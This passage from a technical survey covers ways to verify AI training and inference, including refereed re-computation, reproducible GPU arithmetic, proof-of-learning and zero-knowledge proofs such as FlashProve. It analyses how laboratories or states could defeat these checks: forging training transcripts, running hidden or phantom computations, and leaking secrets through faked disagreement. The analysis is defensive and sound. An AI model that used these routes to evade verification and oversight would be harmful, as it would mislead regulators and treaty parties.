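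Each provider then sends a list of hashes for the disputed step, one per operation, and the referee looks for the first place where the lists differ. Verde uses the Merkle root of this list as the commitment to the checkpoint, so a dishonest provider can't change its list at this stage without contradicting what it committed to earlier.

The referee can often settle a dispute without computing anything. If the providers disagree about which operation belongs at the disputed step, the referee checks the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the last checkpoint or to an earlier operation they agreed on. The referee has to compute only when the providers agree on everything except the output. Even the largest operation in a typical language model splits into pieces that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory, and the referee needs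 roughly a hundredth of the resources required to run the model.

If all the providers cheat in the same way, no dispute arises. If they cheat in different ways, the referee exposes all but one and accepts a wrong answer from the last. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that a network would need providers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they all rented the same data centre. (*Refereed Learning* (2025) applies a related idea to judging models rather than computations.)

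### Why honest runs must match to the last bit

A statistical auditor can tolerate rounding noise because it measures how far apart two numbers are, but comparing hashes shows only whether they match. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of the document databases that language models search, found that changing the number of inputs processed together shifted results on a GPU by about 10⁻⁷ at 32-bit precision and 10⁻⁴ at 16-bit. Nobody using the database would notice shifts this small, but every affected hash would change. Two honest Verde providers with different GPUs could therefore disagree at the first step, and the referee would find one of them at fault only because their hardware differs.

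Gensyn's remedy is RepOps, a library of operations that always add numbers in the same order. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many products. The GPU can compute different entries in any order, or all at once, but RepOps fixes the order in which it adds the terms within each entry. This leaves some parts of the chip idle. The table shows how much longer the work took than with the standard software.

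| Model and GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama 1B, T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama 1B, A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 8B, A100 with more memory | 98% | 126% (light fine-tuning only) |

The paper's introduction puts the overhead for matrix multiplication alone below 30% for large matrices, but its benchmarks show about 35% on one GPU and 60–70% on another. Even at the higher figures, the method needs far less computation than cryptographic proofs, which Arun and colleagues say take at least 10,000 times as much as the original computation. Training Llama 1B twice with RepOps on A100s would take about 3.3 times as much GPU time as training it once normally.

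That overhead is for small models on a single GPU at 32-bit precision. Developers usually work at lower precision to save memory and time, and they spread large models over many GPUs, which have to combine their partial sums over a network. RepOps did not set the order in which GPUs combine those sums, and Arun and colleagues left that to future work.

Other developers claim much smaller slowdowns under easier conditions. EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* reports identical output across 10,000 inference runs, including runs on separate machines with the same type of GPU, with about 1.8% more delay. The figure is the vendor's own, and it is easier to get identical output from two H100s than from an H100 and a gaming card. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the rounding problem by computing with whole numbers, whose sum is the same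 in any order, and gets the same bits from a CPU and a GPU. It compares its speed only with its own slow reference version, so its speed relative to normal inference is unclear.

### Earlier attempts to prove a training run

Before Verde appeared, governance researchers were already trying to check training by repeating parts of it. Their task was harder because they had only one prover and no rival to dispute its results.

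The idea goes back to Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted a developer to be able to show that it had really trained a model, for example in a dispute over ownership. The developer logs the weights at intervals during training, along with the data and settings used in between. The verifier later re-runs an interval and accepts it if

d(W′, W) ≤ ε,

where W is the logged result, W′ is the result of the re-run, d measures the distance between them, and ε is a tolerance for hardware noise. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) uses the same condition to define a valid log. A verifier on a budget re-runs the intervals in which the weights moved furthest, on the assumption that honest training makes small changes.

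Some of the same researchers soon reported weaknesses in the scheme in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). A forger who already has the finished weights can choose supposedly random starting weights that are close to them, or construct batches of training data that push the weights in the desired direction. Re-running such a step does not expose the forgery, because training on the forged data does produce the logged result.

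*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made the training log part of a plan for policing AI laboratories and states. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a training transcript (the data, settings and intermediate weights) that explained each snapshot. Both sides would check that retraining from the transcript led to the snapshot, and that no other valid transcript could have done so. Sampling could also reveal a training run that the owner had not reported. Shavit presented the plan as an outline with open problems, the largest being how to tell a true transcript from a forged one.

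Four months later, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to solve this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They set a stricter standard than proof-of-learning, which only had to resist forgeries that cost less than honest training. The weaker standard is reasonable when the cheat wants credit for work it did not do, but a laboratory trying to hide that it trained on forbidden data may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the model.

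Choi and colleagues deal with forged starting points by making the developer commit in advance to a random seed, which then determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. To catch invented checkpoints, they use a side effect of training. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and the advantage fades as training continues. For a piece of text d and weights W, they define memorization as

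M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the average loss on unseen text is 3.0 and the loss on d is 2.8, then M is 0.2. In an honest transcript, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d.

The verifier can use the same effect to check whether the developer skipped some of the data. Suppose the verifier ranks unseen texts by how much M changed between two checkpoints and sets a cutoff at the bottom tenth. Texts the model trained on should seldom fall below that cutoff. If 2% of the declared training texts do, the developer skipped at most about 20% of them, since 0.02 divided by 0.10 is 0.2. The check needs only a small sample of the texts, and the whole procedure can use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. A full re-run would settle more, but a government that did this routinely would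 need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

In experiments on GPT-2 and models of up to a billion parameters, the method detected every known attack on proof-of-learning that a forger could use at scale. However, Choi and colleagues do not claim to have proved it secure, and they expect it to miss a transcript that is false in only a few places. This weakness matters if the forbidden material is a small collection of papers on pathogens. Arun and colleagues think such methods may be suitable only for low-value tasks.

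The verifier must also see the weights and training data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust to license training data and recommends proof-of-learning to check that developers have trained only on licensed data. It says developers would probably hesitate to hand over their transcripts. Governments have not adopted any of these methods as a routine check. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that rules based on training compute still rely on self-reporting because there is no technical way to verify training.

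### Exact replay of ordinary GPU work

Verde got rid of the tolerance ε by requiring special software on every provider's machine. A laboratory would resist a 67% slowdown from such software. In a system overview, Cankaya expects the whole verification system to be politically acceptable only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. More recent methods leave the prover's software unchanged and have the verifier reproduce the prover's rounding errors.

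In experiments on inference, Cankaya found that most of the apparent randomness disappears once the type of chip, the software version and the shape of the data are fixed. Two A100s rented from different companies produced identical bits. The only exception found was an instruction that lets different parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and it remained only in some routines for compressed models. Cankaya then wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. It correctly predicted the intermediate results of Qwen3 4B, mostly one block at a time but also for one complete pass through the model.

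In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) report similar success in repeating a GPU's matrix multiplications on a CPU, for training as well as inference. Boneh and others had earlier proposed that the prover compute at higher precision and keep a log of its rounding decisions. Arun and colleagues put that log at 18 megabytes per training step for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With exact replay, a laboratory can use its normal software and record its settings. The only setting that keeps changing during inference is the batch size, the number of requests the GPU handles together.

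A verifier who can replay training exactly could set ε to zero in the proof-of-learning test. A forged transcript would then have to end on exactly the finished weights. The seed would still have to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a laboratory could train in secret and present the resulting weights as its random starting point. Nobody has yet shown exact replay of a training run spread over thousands of GPUs.

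Exact replay can also help check a completeness claim, which Verde was not built to do. If a laboratory adds an undeclared request to a batch, the extra request usually changes how the GPU adds the numbers for the declared ones, so a replay at the declared batch size will not match. But in Cankaya's measurements, batches of four and five requests sometimes gave the first request identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The contents of the other requests never affected the result, so a mismatch would show only that somebody had misreported the batch size.

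Customers want the same answer however busy the GPU is, but regulators could use the variation to detect hidden requests. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that changing the batch size altered 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens, even when the model always took its top-ranked token. Its remedy recomputes only the steps where the top-ranked tokens are nearly tied, which were 15% to 50% of steps depending on the model. This restores the same text but not the same internal values, so it would not satisfy a verifier who hashes those values. Other developers make the internal arithmetic independent of batch size. An early version of this reduced output by about 20%, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its own version. This approach makes replay simpler, but a hidden request no longer leaves a trace in the rounding errors of other requests.

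### Three computers inside the inspected facility

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered having a verifier re-run part of a rival's declared work. They concluded that this would require a data centre that both states could trust, which they called "a tall order". The evaluation environment in Cankaya's system overview is designed to avoid that requirement. Each state supplies a computer it trusts and assumes the other state's computer is hostile. Cankaya recommends using at least three computers, including one from a third party, all built from different parts and running different software.

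The computers are inside the prover's facility, cut off from every other network. Each one receives an identical copy of the randomly selected records and checks them against the hashes the verifier already holds. It then re-runs the declared work and screens it for violations, such as the use of an unapproved model. The computers compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the environment unless they agree. When they find no violation, the verifier may receive only the hashes it asked about.

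Nuclear inspectors have used a similar arrangement. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

The paper cites Verde as a precedent for comparing results from different hardware, and the environment needs exact results for the same reason. If an American computer and a Chinese one rounded differently, they might produce different verdicts and block the audit even if neither side had cheated. Cankaya therefore wants the prover to log the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among GPUs, and every batch size.

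Re-running a large model takes fast chips, which are too complicated to secure against a hostile state. Cankaya suggests that each party pair a fast, untrusted machine with a small, simple one that it can trust. The small machine passes on the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so that a compromised fast machine cannot just repeat it. The small machine then compares the two answers. As in Verde, a weak but trusted device checks the work of powerful ones that may return false results.

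Verde depends on at least one of several unrelated providers being honest. The treaty version instead assumes that the rivals will not collude, which is fairly safe between hostile states. The verifier will not knowingly let its computer approve a false record, and the prover will not knowingly let its computer leak a secret. Each state only needs its own computer to work properly. The third computer matters more to everyone else, because the two governments might secretly agree to overlook each other's violations.

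The premise is weaker inside one country, where a regulator may want its national champion to win. A laboratory and a friendly regulator could agree on a false result with no rival there to object. A second auditor from an allied country might help.

### What the method loses outside a marketplace

Verde needs a second provider with the same weights and data, and a frontier laboratory would be foolish to give a competitor a copy just to have its computations checked. The evaluation environment solves the secrecy problem by keeping the copy on the laboratory's premises, but it does not provide a second training run. Verde can catch one false step in a million because another provider has performed all of them, whereas a verifier who re-runs only a sample has to rely on the laboratory's account of the rest.

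Repeating a whole frontier training run would double its cost. The run of 10²⁵ operations on the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs used 6.9 million GPU-hours. If it had a million steps, each took about 7 GPU-hours. Cankaya thinks the whole evaluation environment might fit into three server racks. If each party had one rack with 70 similar GPUs, it could repeat one step in about six minutes, a thousand steps in four days, or a hundredth of the run in six weeks. These times assume the GPUs work as efficiently as the original cluster, which is the best case. Cankaya's program for imitating one chip on another is not optimized for speed.

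A sample of a thousand random steps would almost certainly catch a laboratory that had falsified 1% of them. If it had falsified 0.1%, the chance would fall to about 63%, and a single false step in a million would go undetected 999 times out of 1,000. Sampling is therefore good enough to check that a run broadly used the declared data and method, but it is much weaker against a backdoor if the laboratory can plant one in a few steps. The verifier would also have to choose the steps during training, as soon as the laboratory had committed to each one, because the laboratory couldn't store the weights from before and after all million steps.

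Verde might be more useful for safety tests, which usually cost far less than training. If a laboratory gave two government institutes access to the same model and they got different results from the same automated test, Verde's search could find the operation where their runs first differed. The institutes would have to agree on the model, the questions and the random seeds beforehand. The search would settle only whether both had run the test correctly, not whether it was a good test.

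Disputes also end differently in the two systems. Verde's referee identifies the provider that erred, and the network can withhold that provider's pay. In the evaluation environment, the prover fails outright only if it cannot produce a record that matches its hash. A re-run that differs from the record does not prove fraud, and if the trusted computers disagree with each other, there is no verdict. In Cankaya's design, both situations lead to an investigation.

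A state whose computer is about to confirm a violation can make it disagree with the others on purpose to block the verdict. The other side would learn that something was wrong but not what, and the offender could blame a fault. The verifier could also abuse disagreement, because its machine has access to the prover's secrets. It could program the machine to disagree whenever a certain secret bit is 1 and agree when it is 0, which would leak one bit each time. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many faults each side may have before they count as suspicious.

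Verde's search could shorten some of these investigations, although Cankaya does not propose this. Two computers with different results could compare hashes inside the sealed environment until they found the first operation on which they differed, then narrow that operation down to a single multiplication and addition. Inspectors from both sides could check that step with pencil and paper, but doing so would reveal a few numbers from the model. They would then know which machine had made the mistake, but not whether its owner had intended it.

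## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference and training

Anybody who re-runs a laboratory's work needs a copy of its model, even if the copy never leaves a sealed room on the laboratory's premises. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. The laboratory does the extra work itself and produces a file that the verifier can check without seeing the model. For one reply from a language model, the laboratory might prove this statement:

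There is a set of weights W with the fingerprint c, and the model with weights W turns the prompt x into the reply y.

The verifier knows c, x and y, but not W. If the statement is true, an honest laboratory can always produce a proof that passes, and if it is false, a dishonest one has practically no chance of doing so. The verifier learns nothing about W except that the statement is true. Cryptographers call the proof a zkSNARK if it is also short, quick to check and can be sent in a single message.

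Blockchain developers wanted these proofs mainly for speed. On a blockchain like Ethereum, thousands of computers repeat every transaction because their operators don't trust each other, which is safe but slow. On a network such as Starknet, one machine processes a large batch of transactions and proves the result, and the rest only have to check the proof. Transactions on these networks are usually public, so secrecy matters less than quick checking, but a laboratory needs both.

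Some of these developers soon turned to AI, because a program on a blockchain cannot run a large neural network but can check a proof that somebody else ran one. In *The Cost of Intelligence*, an early study, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023) examined the resources such proofs would require. The two fields still share people and tools. StarkWare, the company that develops Starknet, contributed to Anthropic's proof system, FlashProve, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that FlashProve's proofs belong to the same family as Starknet's.

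### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and a verifier can check a matrix product without repeating it. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where

A = [1 2; 3 4],  B = [5 6; 7 8],  C = [19 22; 43 50],

with semicolons between the rows. The verifier picks a random pair of numbers, say r = (1, 10), and multiplies both sides by it. B × r is (65, 87), and A × (65, 87) is (239, 543). C × r is also (239, 543), so the claim passes. If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, C × r would have been (239, 553) and the claim would have failed. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this test takes about 300 million multiplications, while computing the product in the ordinary way takes a trillion.

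Modern proof systems extend the idea to a whole computation. The prover writes out the computation in a redundant form, so that one false step would corrupt a large share of the entries. It commits to the entries with a Merkle root, then reveals a few of them, chosen by hashing the commitment. In Lim and Yong's attack on sampled proofs, the prover keeps trying until the selection is favourable. That attack fails here because each attempt is so unlikely to succeed that no computer could make enough of them.

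These checks require exact equality. On a GPU, rounding would make the two sides of the matrix test differ slightly even if the prover was honest, and a verifier who tolerated small differences could accept false results. Proof systems therefore work in a finite field, where they compute with whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. If the prime were 101, 60 + 70 would give 29. Every result is exact, and the order of the additions doesn't matter.

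To use such a system, a prover must first convert the model's weights and intermediate results into whole numbers. The proof then covers the converted model, which differs slightly from the one that normally runs on the GPU. Finite-field arithmetic also lacks the exponentials and comparisons that neural networks use constantly, so the prover needs additional methods to handle them, often using large tables of precomputed values.

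These proofs take so much computation that early systems were limited to small models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang review several of these systems in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. ZKML needed about an hour to prove one inference by an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. zkLLM took under 15 minutes to prove an inference by a 13-billion-parameter model, which a GPU can run without a proof in a fraction of a second.

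### FlashProve: one reply from one committed model

Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype with open code, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two dangers: a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user. It also suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

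A provider first computes a fingerprint of its exact weights, which takes about 39 minutes and has to be repeated after roughly 16 million requests. The customer downloads 6.5 megabytes of fingerprint data once. When a reply is finished, the provider feeds the prompt and the reply to the proving software, which can work on all the tokens in parallel because the text already exists. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes. The customer can check it without a GPU in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

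Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only 17 billion of those parameters, and the prover has to handle only those. The prover loads the weights from main memory a few layers at a time, so it needs only one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At its best reliable setting, it processes 24 requests together at about 111 tokens a second. That batch takes nearly four minutes, while a single request takes about one minute.

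*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) had shown a few months earlier how to prove complete replies from two smaller models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) had already proposed zero-knowledge proofs as a remedy for providers who swap in smaller models, but *DeepProve* describes that system as a partial implementation for a single token. Both DeepProve and FlashProve save work by checking a finished text instead of proving the whole writing process. The table compares their speeds with those of two other systems, using figures that Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) takes from Anthropic's technical report.

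| System | Model | Tokens proved per minute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | about 1.2 |
| Attestable (company's own figure, code unpublished) | Another model | 3,180–4,620 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 6,600 |

The systems ran on different hardware, so the table gives only a rough idea of their relative speeds. DeepProve's proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check. Its developers reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the proving over several machines. Unlike FlashProve, DeepProve also works on dense models, in which every token uses all the weights.

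### What it costs to prove one request in 100,000

Proving a text with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as processing it with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and about 94 times at the heaviest load that Anthropic tested. If a provider proved one request in 100,000, the extra cost would be

72 / 100,000 = 0.072%,

or 0.094% at the higher figure. Both are Anthropic's own measurements. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, adds that the comparison is only with the time it takes to read a prompt. Writing a reply takes longer, so the extra cost relative to a real service is probably lower than these percentages.

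A service with a billion requests a day would have to prove 10,000 of them. At 1,024 tokens each, the proofs would take one H100 26 hours, so two would be enough. The auditor would receive 188 gigabytes of proofs a day and could check them on three processor cores. By the sampling formula for random audits, 10,000 perfect checks give a 95% chance of catching a provider that substitutes another model on 0.03% of requests. The auditor should draw the sample only after the provider has committed to all the day's replies. This order is possible because FlashProve works on finished text.

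At these rates, the computation required is no longer a good reason to dismiss zero-knowledge proofs for checking a deployed model. FlashProve takes less time than IMMACULATE's prototype and needs no protected hardware, even though it proves a stricter claim. However, ordinary replies would fail its test.

### Ordinary replies fail the exact test

The version of Maverick that Anthropic proved uses 4-bit weights and integer arithmetic, and always picks its top-ranked token. Commercial services usually run models in floating-point arithmetic and choose tokens partly at random. Ticong found a comparison in FlashProve's documentation in which Anthropic's team scored 192 stored replies from a conventional floating-point version against the integer model. None of the replies matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position. The team did not run the full cryptographic check on them,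 but an honest provider that served customers in the usual way would presumably fail it almost every time.

A provider could avoid this by serving the integer version to everyone. That would mean rebuilding a commercial service around the proof system, and FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many conversations contain. The auditor could instead use a looser rule that FlashProve supports, which accepts tokens that rank slightly below the top. Ticong warns that the customer cannot be certain how the provider generated a reply that passes the looser rule. Two states would then have to negotiate the tolerance, just as they would with a statistical check.

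An exact match has advantages when the prover is a laboratory or a state. A larger budget does not help a laboratory forge a proof. The prompt also determines every token of the reply, so the prover cannot use rounding noise to hide messages in it. However, the prover might still hide data in the 19-megabyte proof, through the random numbers it chooses to mask the weights.

Even an exact proof shows only that the committed model gives the same reply to the same prompt, not that it wrote the original reply. Suppose a laboratory commits to one model but serves a retrained version that behaves differently only for requests from one ministry. Whenever the two models give the same reply, the laboratory can run the committed model afterwards and produce a valid proof. The auditor will detect the substitution only by sampling a request on which the two models differ.

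### Whose fingerprint, and whose software

Lagrange, the company behind DeepProve, advertises it as a way to replace trust in institutions with cryptographic guarantees, but some of that trust is hard to replace. Ticong points out that a trusted party has to vouch for the model's fingerprint. A customer who gets the fingerprint from the provider learns only that the replies are consistent with some fixed model, which might be the cheap one. In a safety audit, the auditor could vouch for the fingerprint by demanding proofs for some of the model's test answers, which would tie the fingerprint to the model under test.

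The auditor must also test the build that customers will use. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, compressed several open models and found that they still passed the usual refusal tests, although about a quarter of their open-ended answers contained stereotypes. He is not sure that stronger compression makes models more biased, but he argues that an evaluation is valid only for the exact build tested. If a laboratory submitted its full-precision model for testing and then published the fingerprint of a 4-bit integer version, every later proof could be valid but apply to an untested model.

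Anthropic wrote mathematical proofs of the protocol's security in Lean, a language that lets software check each step of an argument. The repository includes a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly, so a person still has to compare them. An error in the fast verifier could let a false proof through. An error in the proving program could not make a sound verifier accept a false proof, but it might expose part of the weights, and Anthropic has not formally verified that program. The time it takes to produce a proof may also leak information about the weights, which Anthropic left for later work.

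FlashProve hides only the model's weights, so the architecture is public. This is harmless for an open model like Maverick, but a frontier laboratory may regard its architecture as a trade secret, and a state that believes its rival steals secrets would be unlikely to want to reveal the architecture of its own models.

### From a single reply to a training run

A training run processes trillions of tokens, and each step must calculate new weights as well as predictions. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000 and would also reveal the model's architecture. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

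In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a protocol that they estimate would add only 2% to 10% to the cost of training. It would avoid most of the cost of proving by covering only randomly chosen pieces of the run, and it would keep the model's architecture secret. Nobody has yet built or tested the whole protocol.

1. The laboratory writes a private specification of one training step, which lists the layers and their sizes, the numerical precision, the batch size, the random seeds and the way the GPUs exchange data. It then publishes h = H(H(s), R(D), R(W₀)), where H is a hash function, s is the specification, and R(D) and R(W₀) are the Merkle roots of the training data and the starting weights.
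2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The laboratory performs one complete training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the genesis proof, and the resulting weights W₁ are the starting point for the rest of the run.
3. At every later step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate results in each layer. A model with 100 layers would produce 600 roots a step. The laboratory publishes them in a chain, in which each link depends on the one before.
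4. From time to time, the auditor signs the latest link, after which the laboratory can no longer change the record. Only then does the auditor reveal which step, which set of results and which entries it wants to check. The laboratory repeats the step from stored weights and proves that the chosen entries are correct and match the published roots.

The laboratory can also commit in advance to limits on the run. Take a limit on the total number of operations, F_max. If step t uses f(t) operations, each proof includes a running total

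F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t)

and passes only if F(t) ≤ F_max. If every step takes 10¹⁹ operations and the limit is 10²⁵, a proof for step 1,000,001 will fail. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for models that may pose systemic risks. A laboratory could make similar commitments about the absence of a reinforcement-learning phase, or about the share of its training data that a public filter would flag as dangerous.

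The running total covers only the recorded run. A laboratory could stop that run at the limit, copy the final weights to another cluster and continue training there without producing more proofs. A regulator could not detect this from the proofs, which would all be valid.

### Proving the GPU's own rounding

Earlier systems replaced the model's arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. This is often acceptable for checking a reply, but it does not show that a laboratory ran a particular sequence of GPU operations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the GPU's arithmetic unchanged and proving that it rounded correctly.

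A prover can use exact whole-number arithmetic to show that a result was rounded correctly. For example, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61 at three significant digits. To prove this, the prover shows that 123 × 456 = 56,088 and that this is within 50 of 56,100. The proposed system would do the same in binary, after splitting each number into its sign, exponent and digits. Each multiply-add would need about 90 small equations. If the system instead emulated the GPU in general-purpose software, each multiply-add would take about 1,000 processor cycles, and the prover would have to prove every cycle.

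The random-vector test for a matrix product no longer works on rounded numbers, so the auditor has to check individual entries instead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 4,605 entries at a time. If at least 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing them all is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

This check is very likely to catch a laboratory that has falsified a whole layer. The chance of detection falls to 37% if only one entry in 10,000 is false, and it is far lower for a single change in a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, which has 268 million entries. FlashProve avoids this weakness within the text it proves, because the redundant form spreads any error widely. The training protocol commits to the raw results, so a false number affects only one entry. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that they accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for efficiency.

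Sampling also accounts for most of the difference between the newer estimate and the older one. For that matrix, checking 4,605 entries rather than all of them reduces the work about 58,000 times, while the special equations for floating-point arithmetic reduce it only about 11 times. The two estimates therefore cover different amounts of checking. Proving every operation in a training run would still take an enormous amount of computation.

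Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) make a similar trade for inference in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. They consider full proofs too computationally demanding to be practical, and have the prover commit to a record of the computation and open entries along random paths through it. On models that included Llama 2 7B, this cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. A regulator's choice between the two methods depends on the suspected violation. Sampled openings require little enough computation to be used constantly against broad substitution, while a full proof is more useful when a small change in one important reply would matter.

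### Two to ten per cent, on paper

The cost estimate by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is a projection for a $100 million run of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta.

| Component | Estimated addition to training cost |
|---|---|
| Making the GPUs give identical results every time | 1.6–8.2% |
| Computing the Merkle roots | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing recent weights | Less than 0.1% |
| Total | About 2–10% |

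The figure for identical results comes from Llama 7B on eight H100s, but a real run of the larger model used 16,384. The figure for Merkle roots assumes an optimized program that does not yet exist. The simpler program described adds 1.6% to 3.3%, which would raise the total to 3–12%. The table also leaves out the cost of the proofs, estimated at a fraction of a per cent of the training budget.

The way a laboratory divides a model among its GPUs could matter more than any of these. The estimate holds if each GPU stores a share of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them. Large runs often also use tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share a single multiplication and then add up their partial results. Making those sums repeatable with today's software would cut communication speed between the GPUs by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to avoid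 this loss but have not yet built it.

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of the last 100 training steps takes 81 terabytes, a modest amount for a large cluster. Keeping copies from a million steps would take 810 petabytes. An auditor checking an older step would have to rely on the laboratory to restart from a saved checkpoint and reproduce every rounding error up to that step.

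They forecast a working proof of concept within about 36 months, or around the middle of 2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They also list thirteen open problems to solve first. FlashProve is some reason for optimism, since it proves tokens from Maverick several thousand times faster than Anthropic reports for VerInf. But FlashProve sped up integer inference on one GPU, while the training protocol depends on exact floating-point results from thousands of GPUs. The forecast seems possible for a demonstration on a cooperative laboratory's cluster, but it gives little indication of when a hostile state would accept the system.

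### The kinds of training it does not cover

The protocol covers only the pre-training of dense models in one data centre. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose it because it still takes more computation than any other phase and every later version of a model starts from it. They say additions to the design could cover other kinds of training, but some of these additions could be difficult.

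Many leading open models are mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 has about a trillion, of which it uses roughly 32 billion for each token. FlashProve works only on models of this type, and the training protocol does not yet work on them, so a laboratory cannot currently use both systems on the same model. It might prove a mixture of experts' replies but not its training, or a dense model's training but not its replies.

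The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from scores on its own answers. This kind of training is increasingly important for the abilities of frontier models, possibly including dangerous abilities. A laboratory cannot publish a Merkle root of the training data before reinforcement learning starts, because the model writes much of that data during training. The auditor would need proofs of the model's answers and their scores, as well as of the changes to the weights.

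A company could evade the protocol by choosing one of these methods. Even if it complied fully during pre-training, it could afterwards do the part of the training that a treaty forbids. Laboratories also spread training over several data centres, and the protocol does not yet cover the traffic between them. In its present form, the protocol could support a claim that one dense base model stayed below a compute threshold, but not a claim about everything that went into the finished product.

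### A valid proof of work on another machine

A zero-knowledge proof can't show which hardware ran a computation. Suppose a state declares that its inspected cluster of 100,000 GPUs is training a weather model for 30 days, publishes a Merkle root at every step, and answers every challenge with a valid proof. The state could be training the weather model on a hidden cluster and using the inspected one to train a weapon-design model. The proofs would still be valid, because training the weather model would produce the same numbers on either cluster.

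The genesis proof prevents one version of this fraud, in which the state trained the weather model the year before and kept the results. Every later set of weights depends on W₁, and W₁ depends on examples that the auditor chose at random, so the run must have taken place after that choice. The proof does not show where the run took place.

A state may not need a hidden cluster to run undeclared work. If its GPUs can finish the weather model in 15 days, it can publish the results slowly over 30 and use the remaining time for something else. To detect this, the auditor would have to know how fast the declared work could run, and a laboratory with better software than its inspectors would have an advantage.

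The same problem affects a use Anthropic has in mind for FlashProve. Razzaq reports that regulators could use the proofs to confirm that hardware is serving inference, which would support rules on the pace of AI development. A count of proved tokens shows that some machine did at least that much work. If a laboratory declares that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second when it can produce 4,000, half the cluster is free for training. Proofs for a random sample of replies would not reveal the spare capacity.

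Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recognize that a laboratory could fabricate a consistent set of commitments for what they call phantom computations. They therefore add an independent witness on the network, which hashes the data that machines in the inspected cluster exchange during training. When the auditor challenges a step, the laboratory must show that its declared computation would have produced the same traffic. A state could then run the weather model elsewhere only if it also sent the right data through the inspected cables at the right time.

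They propose two kinds of witness. One is a network tap that the auditor owns and installs on the cables. The other is a programmable network card, already in the laboratory's machines, that signs a hash of the traffic passing through it. The card would be easier to deploy, but they consider it weaker against an adversary who can tamper with its software or supply chain. Neither device would detect traffic between GPUs inside a single machine, so both could miss work that fits within one machine. For that traffic, they suggest protected hardware in the GPUs, which would require the auditor to trust the chip manufacturer.

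## Hardware attestation: who has to trust the chip maker

A zero-knowledge proof does not show which machine did the work. A chip that can sign statements about itself can provide some of that information, and it uses far less computing time than a proof. But the verifier has to trust the chip's maker, which may be based in the prover's own country.

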